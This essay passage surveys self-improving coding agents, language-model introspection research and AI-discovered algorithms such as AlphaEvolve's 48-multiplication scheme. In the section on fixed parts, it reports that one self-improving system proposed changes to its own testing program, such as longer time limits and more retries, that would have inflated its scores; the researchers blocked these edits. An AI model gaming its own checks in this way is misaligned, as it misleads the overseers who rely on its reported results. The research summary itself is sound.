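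The Bradley–Terry model combines the verdicts by giving each agent a strength *θ*. The probability that the judge prefers agent *i* to agent *j* is *θ<sub>i</sub>* / (*θ<sub>i</sub>* + *θ<sub>j</sub>*), so an agent of strength 3 should win three times in four against an agent of strength 1. The system ranks the agents by strength and uses this ranking, along with test scores, to decide which agents to modify and which to test first.

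With o3-mini solving the problems, this method found an agent that scored 35.1% on Polyglot, compared with 29.8% for a search without the judge. The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the test scores, and much better when the judge read whole files than when it read only lists of changes.

In another experiment, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the judge chose a better agent than the search score did. The agent with the best score during the search solved 19 of 50 problems, compared with 14 for the starting agent. But over three repeats of the full benchmark, it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge chose an agent that had solved 18 of the 50, which averaged 36.7%. From the code alone, the judge had identified that the first agent's main new feature, a routine for checking its own work, was switched off by default. Only one search was run with each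 setting, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the fault was real and the score did not reveal it.

In November, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed task scores from the search. In each generation, its ELITE system has a language model read the current agent's code, identify seven limitations and write a separate fix for each. The model then checks which changes in the seven modified agents work well together, duplicate each other or conflict, and writes a new agent that combines the compatible ones.

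They compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel machines, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. The two older systems selected agents by their scores on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The final agents then attempted those same problems and two other sets that none of the systems had used:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
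|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The older systems improved greatly on the problems they had used for selection and hardly at all on the others. ELITE's gains carried over better, which suggests that selecting by score had adapted the older agents to one set of problems. With a different language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE still did best on the two new sets, but its lead was smaller.

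ELITE still needs fixed programs to check that each modified agent runs, uses its tools correctly and changes only what it may change. Without these checks, the final agents averaged 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% on the three sets, worse than the starting agent on each. From reading the code, the model could tell which ideas were promising, but it couldn't reliably tell whether they would run.

A judge that correctly predicts which agent will do better, and explains why, has two of the four kinds of understanding. A system that works out how changes will interact before combining them is at least attempting the fourth, redesign. These systems therefore reintroduce understanding into a method that was meant to work without it.

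Whether this counts as self-understanding depends on which model does the reading. In the strongest runs by Fu and colleagues, the judge was a more capable model than the one solving the problems, so one system was mostly understanding another. ELITE is a better candidate because the same model solves the problems, proposes the changes and combines them. But it reads only its scaffold, which is ordinary code, and doesn't need to know anything about how its weights produce an answer.

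### Yudkowsky's objection to blind search

Yudkowsky points out that evolution struggles with changes that help only in combination, and the same objection applies to improvement by selection alone. If one random change in a thousand is the right one, two specific changes will turn up together about once in a million attempts, and three about once in a billion.

An archive helps with this problem because it can keep an agent that has made the first change but not yet the second, even if the agent's score has fallen. But an archive doesn't make a random search any better at finding the second change.

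The objection is much weaker when a language model proposes the changes. In the first successful step of one ELITE run, the starting agent had solved 60.0% of the Pro problems. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven modified versions, and six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh scored 3.3%. Random edits to a working program would almost never do so well. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human code, and it can write several connected changes in a single proposal.

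So these systems show that an AI can improve part of itself without understanding the whole, but they aren't good evidence that blind selection is enough. The knowledge that guides their changes comes largely from people who wrote about software, and it's most useful for the kinds of software those people already knew how to build. Yudkowsky's objection may matter again if a system needs a new kind of design that its training offers little guidance on. The objection would also apply to random changes in the weights, but ordinary training avoids that problem by calculating how to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

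### Fixed parts and diminishing returns

Each of these systems can edit some of its parts but not others:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, including those that change and judge other heuristics | A small protected part of the program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | The language model, the prompt that asks for improvements, the rules of the archive and the tests |
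| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the procedure that proposes changes | The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Fast Tree-search | The coding agent's scaffold | The language models, including the judge, the search procedure and the tests |
| ELITE | The coding agent's scaffold | The language model and the checks that a new agent runs correctly |

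Some of these limits protect the experiment. Fu and colleagues found that their system sometimes proposed changes to the testing program, such as longer time limits or more retries. These could have raised the score without improving the agent, much like the EURISKO heuristic that was credited with discoveries it hadn't made. The researchers blocked such changes by controlling which files the agents could edit.

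The fixed language model is a more important limit. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, analyse how far a system can improve when its weights stay the same. They measure the quality of its work on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each round brings some gain. If the starting quality is *V*<sub>0</sub> and the gains are *η*<sub>1</sub>, *η*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

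> *η*<sub>1</sub> + *η*<sub>2</sub> + *η*<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ 1 − *V*<sub>0</sub>

A system that starts at 0.6 out of 1 can gain at most 0.4. It could make eight gains of 0.05 but no more, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the system can reach only a fixed set of changes, its best possible result may be well below 1.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics is simple. Their more interesting claim is that, without modifying its weights, a system might enlarge the set of changes it can reach. For example, an agent might write a tool that tests part of a program in isolation, then use it to find repairs that it couldn't previously check. Its gains could stay large for a while, but the researchers assume that each set of weights has a final ceiling that no scaffold can raise.

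Their evidence doesn't settle whether this is what happens. They had a coding agent revise its own work over four rounds on 55 software problems, and the gains shrank towards zero, but the problems left at the end were also the hardest. Records of 401 real development sessions showed a similar levelling off, and so did 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment but haven't run it. It would keep the model fixed, add new abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and count how many problems the agent could solve at least once in many attempts.

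The result also depends on the scoring scale. A score capped at 100% must level off even if the system keeps getting more capable, so a flat curve on one benchmark may only mean that the benchmark has no harder problems left. Open-ended work such as scientific research has no obvious maximum score, so the inequality doesn't apply to it unless someone can justify a maximum.

The better scaffolds help models other than the ones they were selected with, which suggests that many of the improvements are general. But a better model can help much more. Ren and colleagues paired the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold with a newer language model, and the combination solved 64.0% of their SWE-bench Verified problems before any self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine had started at 20.0% with an older model and reached 50.0% after 80 rounds of rewriting its scaffold. The comparison is rough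 because the two experiments used different selections of problems, but the newer model seems to have added more than the rewriting did.

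## What language models know about their own workings

The self-improving coding agents rewrite their scaffolds, but most of their ability comes from a language model whose weights they never examine. To redesign that model, a seed AI would have to find out what the weights do. Researchers can test whether a current model knows anything about this by asking it how it reached an answer and comparing its explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

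### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. To find out how, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second network to imitate part of the model in a more readable form. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. The units of the second network, which researchers call features, often respond to only one, such as a number that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues traced which features influenced which others, and found two paths that run side by side:

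- **Rough size.** Features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer, though neither would alone.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found that the same features had produced the 95. The model's account of adding 6 and 9 was roughly right, but it had estimated the size of the sum instead of carrying the 1.

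Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. It learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, and nothing in that process made its explanations match its methods. Similarly, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up plausible reasons for their own behaviour.

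Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model asked for the cosine of a large number sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, though researchers found no sign of one inside it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the hinted answer.

The model could add but had no explanation of how it did so. The researchers understood the addition much better, and they could use what they knew to change the model's answers. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as they expected. This explanation and very small piece of redesign came from people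 studying the model from outside, rather than from the model itself.

The example shows that a model can do something well and describe it wrongly, but not how often this happens. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Planting a concept in a model

A model that can't explain its mechanisms might still have some access to its internal states. In experiments that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations don't. The test works like this:

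1. **Record a concept.** The researcher asks the model to talk about a word such as "bread" and records the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation. Subtracting the average for other words leaves a pattern that represents bread.
2. **Inject it.** A new prompt tells the model that someone may be injecting thoughts into its network and asks whether it detects one. The researcher adds the bread pattern to the activations while the model reads the question and answers.
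3. **Score the answer.** The model has to report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also has to report the thought before using the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.
4. **Check for false alarms.** The researcher asks the same question without injecting anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model didn't say "yes" any more often, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable.

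Most trials failed, sometimes in odd ways. After one injection of the concept "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether models consult their earlier states without being explicitly asked to look inward. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect, so the answer depended partly on the model's earlier state. But the model also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so the same answer can combine real access to an earlier state with invention.

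### Replications

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated them on two of the largest models with public weights, using 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used smaller models and looked for the parts responsible. These are the main results:

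| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-27B with its refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Each figure marked "up to" comes from its best layer, and Qwen's two figures come from different layers. Thirty clean trials are also too few to show that false alarms never happen, since a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could still produce none. But a rate that low wouldn't explain a detection rate above 50%.

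Both open models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is. On this account, the correct answers come mostly from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to use the injected word.

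The work on Gemma supports this separation. Macar and colleagues found features that respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features switch off later ones that by default make the model answer "No". The model names the concept using largely different parts in later layers. Suppressing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, so the ordinary model's answers did not reflect all the information it had about the injections. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the same model answered that it detected a thought about as often without an injection as with one.

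### What the reports depend on

Some of the positive answers have nothing to do with introspection. At one setting, a Qwen model with an injected thought claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains. Hahami, Sinha and Jain found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) that the bias toward answering "yes" was a more serious problem in small models. They used control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, because an injection should make a model with real introspection more likely to answer "yes" only to the question about its own state.

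Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raised a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In Lindsey's main test, the only unusual trials are the ones with an injection, so a model could pass by detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported these new trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

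The same researchers re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better, so the labels could be predicted without access to the activations.

These results limit what Lindsey's main experiment can show, but I would still count detecting a disturbance as a weak form of access. When the text is unchanged, a model can respond to the disturbance only through its activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this to argue that the reports depend on internal states. Singh and colleagues would call it introspection only if the model also represented its own states as states, in the way that some programs can obtain a description of the values they use.

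Other models fail the simpler test as well. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations or components of eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of one altered and one unaltered run, choosing the run whose answer pointed more strongly to a change would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

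The activations still contained the information. Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, and it recognised altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model trained specially for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although the changes were in directions it hadn't seen in training. The larger models in the other studies may introspect better because of their size, but the tests also differed in what the researchers changed and how they asked about it.

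*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) found that good results can be less impressive than they look. The researchers had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Early in its training, the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing, while a probe was right 98.3% of the time. By the end of that training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Altering activations in this way leaves an obvious trace, so a model that can find it may not have access to anything less obvious.

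These experiments suggest that some models have limited and unreliable access to their internal states, but not that they can explain their own workings. A model that reports a thought about bread hasn't identified the mechanism that represents bread or what that mechanism is for. A seed AI could use such reports to notice that something may be wrong with it, but they wouldn't help it design a better system.

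### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

A model's predictions of its own behaviour might also be evidence of self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it was using information the records didn't contain.

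The advantage had limits. The models often failed when the answer they had to predict was long. In another test, Llama 70B learned to predict its own sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained to predict the same behaviour in Llama, was right 76.5%. Training models to predict themselves also didn't clearly improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

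Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reporting something about it. That would explain the failures, because a model produces a long answer one piece at a time and can't work out all of it in a single step. The spam filter predicted its own verdicts the same way, by running a copy of itself.

The same result could arise simply because a model tends to be good at predicting models that resemble it, and no model resembles it more than itself. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues tested this on grammar and found that a model's stated judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models.

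Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore propose a stricter test. In one example, a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. A second model makes the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. If both do equally well, the first model's success is no evidence of inside access, because strange wording is enough to suggest a high temperature. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* applies a similar standard and concludes that most of what models say about themselves is "self-narration" learned from how people write about AI. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed.

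At best, these experiments are evidence that models can predict their own short answers, which the logical limits on self-prediction don't rule out. A seed AI would mostly need to predict the effects of changes to its weights, which these experiments don't test.

One set of results comes closer to explanation. Lindsey recounts that Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to give different factors randomly chosen amounts of importance when making choices. The models could then report those amounts accurately without seeing any of their own choices. If a model correctly reports that it gives price twice as much importance as size, it has partly explained its choices, but it hasn't described how its network compares the two. Singh and colleagues add that the model may have stored a fact about itself during training instead of observing its decisions as it makes them.

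### Models that study networks

A language model could also investigate a network as a researcher would. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 received passages of text with a record of how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's responses to other passages. The closer the predictions were to the real responses, the higher the description scored.

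This is a sensible test, because a correct explanation should help someone make predictions. Most of the explanations scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

A single neuron often has several functions, so no short description fits it. Features are easier to describe, but the network that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them. A person who spent one minute on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, so any complete set of descriptions has to come mostly from machines.

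Descriptions of single features also leave out how the features work together. Someone could correctly label the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" without realising that the model combines them to add. In 2025, people needed a few hours to work out such a combination, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic suggested that AI might help with this too.

This research is evidence that language models can explain neural networks in a limited sense, mostly networks other than themselves. GPT-4 was explaining a much simpler model, whereas a seed AI would have to explain one as complex as itself, though it could do so one part at a time.

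### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can also train a model to report on its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to name injected concepts, including some that weren't used in training, such as "volcano". Macar and colleagues trained a single pattern that, when added to Gemma, raised the detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Together with Ferrara's specially trained model, these results suggest that ordinary models introspect poorly partly because they haven't been trained to do it.

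Naming an injected concept shows only that a model has some access to its internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) sets the harder goal of training models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms faithfully. Its main hypothesis is that a model can do this better than an explainer built from another model, because it has privileged access to its own internals. This is plausible because a model already uses its own internal patterns whenever it produces text, while another model would first have to learn what they mean.

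If the hypothesis is true, a seed AI would have an advantage over any outsider in studying itself. Otherwise, it could still learn about itself, but no better than an equally capable AI studying it from outside. In either case, someone has to know the right explanations before they can train a model to give them or check the ones it gives. Where the mechanism is unknown, training could teach the model to produce more convincing stories, like the one about carrying the 1.

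### What a model is able to report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) offers a possible reason why models can report some of their internal states and not others. The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens picks out the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, which together are called the J-space.

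The model can report what is in its J-space, hold a concept there on request, and use the J-space for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write down. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more demanding abilities.

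Most of what the model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. This may help explain the mistake about addition. If the features that estimate a sum lie outside the J-space, the model couldn't report them and would instead repeat what people usually say. The experiments I have described don't test that explanation directly.

The work is based on a neuroscience theory of how a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Two neuroscientists who study the theory, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic during the research, and some of the later findings came partly from those exchanges.

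The J-space gives a model access to some of the results of its own processing. For example, a model could correctly report that "Texas" came up while it was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. We would learn a step in its reasoning from this report, but not how the network got from Dallas to Texas.

### Studying a copy from outside

The best explanations of language models so far have come from people, who have no introspective access to the models. They had the weights, recorded the activations, changed some of them and observed the effects. An AI with access to its own weights could run the same experiments on a copy of itself, which fits Yudkowsky's view that it could study itself like any other program.

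Ferrara found that the models couldn't report the changes to their activations, but a simple probe could find them. A seed AI in the same position would learn more by training a probe on a copy of itself than by asking itself what it had noticed.

Researchers who study a model from the outside trace its features using a readable network. This network only approximates the model, so they have to check explanations based on it by experimenting on the original. They can follow short calculations much better than long chains of reasoning. An AI that studied a copy of itself would start with the same imperfect tools.

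Introspection could still save a lot of work. Even an unreliable report might suggest which part of the network to examine, and an experiment on the copy could then test that report. This would be useful if it took less work than searching the whole network, which is close to the standard Song and colleagues set for calling something introspection.

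## Whether AI systems have designed new algorithms

An AI that understood one of its own mechanisms would still have to think of a better one. AI systems have been producing algorithms for several years, and their claims are easier to check than a model's reports about its own thoughts, because anyone can run an algorithm. But people use the phrase "new algorithm" for anything from one deleted instruction to a new way of learning. To count as a new algorithm in the sense that matters for a seed AI, a result should pass four tests:

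- **New.** Nobody had published it before.
- **Better.** It beats the best earlier method by a stated measure, such as speed or the number of steps.
- **General.** It works on a whole class of inputs. A record solution to one puzzle doesn't qualify, although the program that found it might.
- **Independent.** No human supplied the idea. People may set the problem, but the step that makes the algorithm work can't already be in the instructions or the starting program.

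The last test is the hardest to apply, because the people who set up a search decide what it can find, and a language model is trained on many human ideas.

### Five earlier systems

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues started with empty programs, each with one part for setup, one for prediction and one for learning. Their search made random edits to fill the programs with basic mathematical operations, and kept the programs that classified small images best. It found small neural networks and the standard way of training them, both of which people had invented decades earlier.

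AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system from 2022, treated multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) as a game in which shorter methods scored higher. AlphaDev, from the same company in 2023, played a similar game with the low-level instructions that sort very short lists. People gave FunSearch, also from 2023, a program with one function missing. It used a language model to write versions of that function and kept the ones that scored well.

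Lion, which Chen, Liang and colleagues described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. At each step, training calculates a gradient *g*, which gives the direction and steepness of the error for each weight. Lion also keeps a running average *m* of past gradients, and changes each weight *w* as follows (leaving out a term that shrinks large weights):

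> *w* ← *w* − *η* × sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount *η*. If the sum in brackets is 0.002 for one weight and −3 for another, the first goes down by *η* and the second goes up by *η*. Lion needs less memory than Adam, the usual optimizer, because Adam also stores a second average.

| System | New? | Better by what measure? | How general? | What did people supply? |
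|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Mostly rediscoveries | Accuracy on small image tasks | Any data of the same form | The three-part program and the basic operations |
| AlphaTensor | Yes | 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices instead of 49 | Only arithmetic with 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 | The idea of treating the problem as a game |
| AlphaDev | Yes, though the changes were small | Up to 70% faster on very short lists, 1.7% on very long ones | Short lists, which longer sorting routines also use | The task and the permitted instructions |
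| FunSearch | Yes | A record in one geometrical puzzle, and fewer bins when packing items | The packing rule is general, but the record isn't | A program with a gap in it |
| Lion | A new combination of familiar parts | Up to five times less computing on one image dataset, but little gain on some other tasks | Many kinds of network | An existing optimizer as the starting point, and a simplified final version |

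Lion comes closest to what a seed AI would need, because a better optimizer can improve the training of almost any network. But the search that found Lion couldn't use a better optimizer, so finding Lion didn't make the search more capable.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch from single functions to whole programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a first program, which can be very simple, and an evaluator. The system then repeats three steps:

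1. **Proposal.** It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt. Language models read the prompt and write changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model provides many ideas, while a slower and more capable one provides better ones.
2. **Scoring.** The evaluator runs each new program and measures the result, for example by timing it.
3. **Selection.** Correct programs with high scores go into the database and can become the parents of later ones.

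If the system kept only the best program, it would soon be working on small variations of a single idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. One is to let several populations of programs evolve separately. The other is to sort programs by features such as length, so that a short program doesn't compete with a long one.

This process is much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop, except that AlphaEvolve normally works on problems that people give it rather than on its own code. Because it relies on an evaluator, it is useful only for tasks in which a computer can measure success automatically, such as reducing running time.

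### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns 4×4 matrices. To multiply two 2×2 matrices *A* and *B* in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The top right entry of the answer, for example, is *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub>, and Strassen calculates it as

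> *a*<sub>11</sub>(*b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>) + (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>)*b*<sub>22</sub>

This still takes two multiplications, but both products are also useful for other entries, and overall the method saves one.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of smaller 2×2 matrices. Strassen's method therefore applies twice, once to the blocks and once within them, and takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48. The reduction grows when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, split all the way down to single numbers, the new scheme takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It also takes more additions, which offset some of the benefit.

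AlphaEvolve started from a minimal program that searched for multiplication schemes by adjusting their coefficients, and improved that program in 15 steps. The changes affected how the search started, how it measured error and how it adjusted the coefficients. The improved program then found the scheme with 48 products. Both the search algorithm and the multiplication algorithm were new, but the language models wrote only the search algorithm.

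### How new the scheme was

The announcement described the scheme as an improvement on the best method known since 1969. But Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result. His paper appeared in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve.

The two schemes are different, though. AlphaEvolve's original version used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but Dumas and his co-authors used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to turn it into an equivalent scheme that uses only fractions. In a later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) report that Kaporin's scheme can't be rewritten without complex numbers, so the two schemes aren't equivalent.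 On its page *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still credits AlphaEvolve with the first scheme of this kind over the complex numbers.

A method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but it works only if *ab* equals *ba*. Matrices, unlike ordinary numbers, don't generally satisfy this condition, so a program can't multiply larger matrices by dividing them into blocks and applying the method repeatedly. AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't have this restriction.

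In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Davis (2025) doubted that the scheme had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for ordinary matrices he put the true number of multiplications somewhere between 50 and 144, depending on how many of the 48 are complex. This was a good objection to the original version, but it no longer applied once the version with fractions appeared within weeks. His other doubt still stands, which is that mathematicians already knew methods where the number of multiplications grows much more slowly with the size of the matrix, although those methods are useless in practice.

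The scheme passes the first three tests, though only narrowly on novelty. It's new as a scheme, takes one fewer multiplication than the best established alternative, and works for every pair of 4×4 matrices. It also mostly passes the fourth, since nobody told AlphaEvolve which products to use. But people chose the problem and the general search method, and mathematicians had to make the result convenient for ordinary numbers. Nobody has yet found a scheme with 47 multiplications that works outside arithmetic with 0 and 1. Epoch AI lists finding one as an open problem and warns that more computing power alone might solve it without providing mathematical insight.

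The announcement also reports that AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. The arrangement is a discovery, but it is a single object, so it doesn't pass the test of generality.

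### Savings at Google and in training Gemini

Google has put several of AlphaEvolve's algorithms to use. All the figures are the company's own:

- A rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year.
- A better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.
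- Changes to another routine, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, made it up to 32.5% faster.
- A rewritten circuit for matrix multiplication removed some unnecessary parts, and Google planned to build it into a future chip.

Davis found these results impressive, though he thought Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. The scheduling rule passes the tests well, because Google's engineers can read it and it works on whatever jobs arrive. Still, a small percentage improvement saves a very large company a lot, so the savings don't by themselves show that the algorithm was hard to find.

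The saving in training is the most relevant to a seed AI, because Gemini models proposed a change to the program that trains Gemini models. However, the routine they sped up was a small part of training. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of the total, the routine originally accounted for about 5% of Gemini's training time. Even a version that took no time would have saved only about 5%.

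*AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, says the company regularly uses the system to design its chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should remove from its cache, a small store of quickly accessible data. Comparable work by people had taken months.

*ArchAgent* (2026) gives more detail about a system that designed four such rules. On records of Google's workloads, the system took two days to find a rule whose speedup was 5.3% better than the best earlier rule's. On a standard set of programs, the gain was only 0.9% and took 18 days. The system could also tune a rule to a particular workload, which gained 2.4% on the standard set but made the rule less general.

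### Separating the human and machine contributions

It's usually impossible to tell how much of a result came from the people who set up the search. A study of large matrices is an exception. The ordinary method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and Strassen's takes about *n*<sup>2.807</sup>. Mathematicians use *ω* for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. Nobody knows its value, but each method puts an upper limit on it.

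In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on *ω*, the matrix multiplication exponent, from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They used an existing mathematical framework in which any valid choice of parameters gives an upper bound on *ω*, so the task is to find parameters that give a smaller bound. They restated the problem so that they could handle a larger version, with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and designed an optimizer for it. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimizer.

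The researchers' own optimizer lowered the bound by about 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's changes brought the total reduction to about 0.000162. So people achieved about 60% of the improvement and AlphaEvolve about 40%. This split somewhat understates AlphaEvolve's contribution, since later gains are often harder. But AlphaEvolve started from a problem that people had already put into a convenient form.

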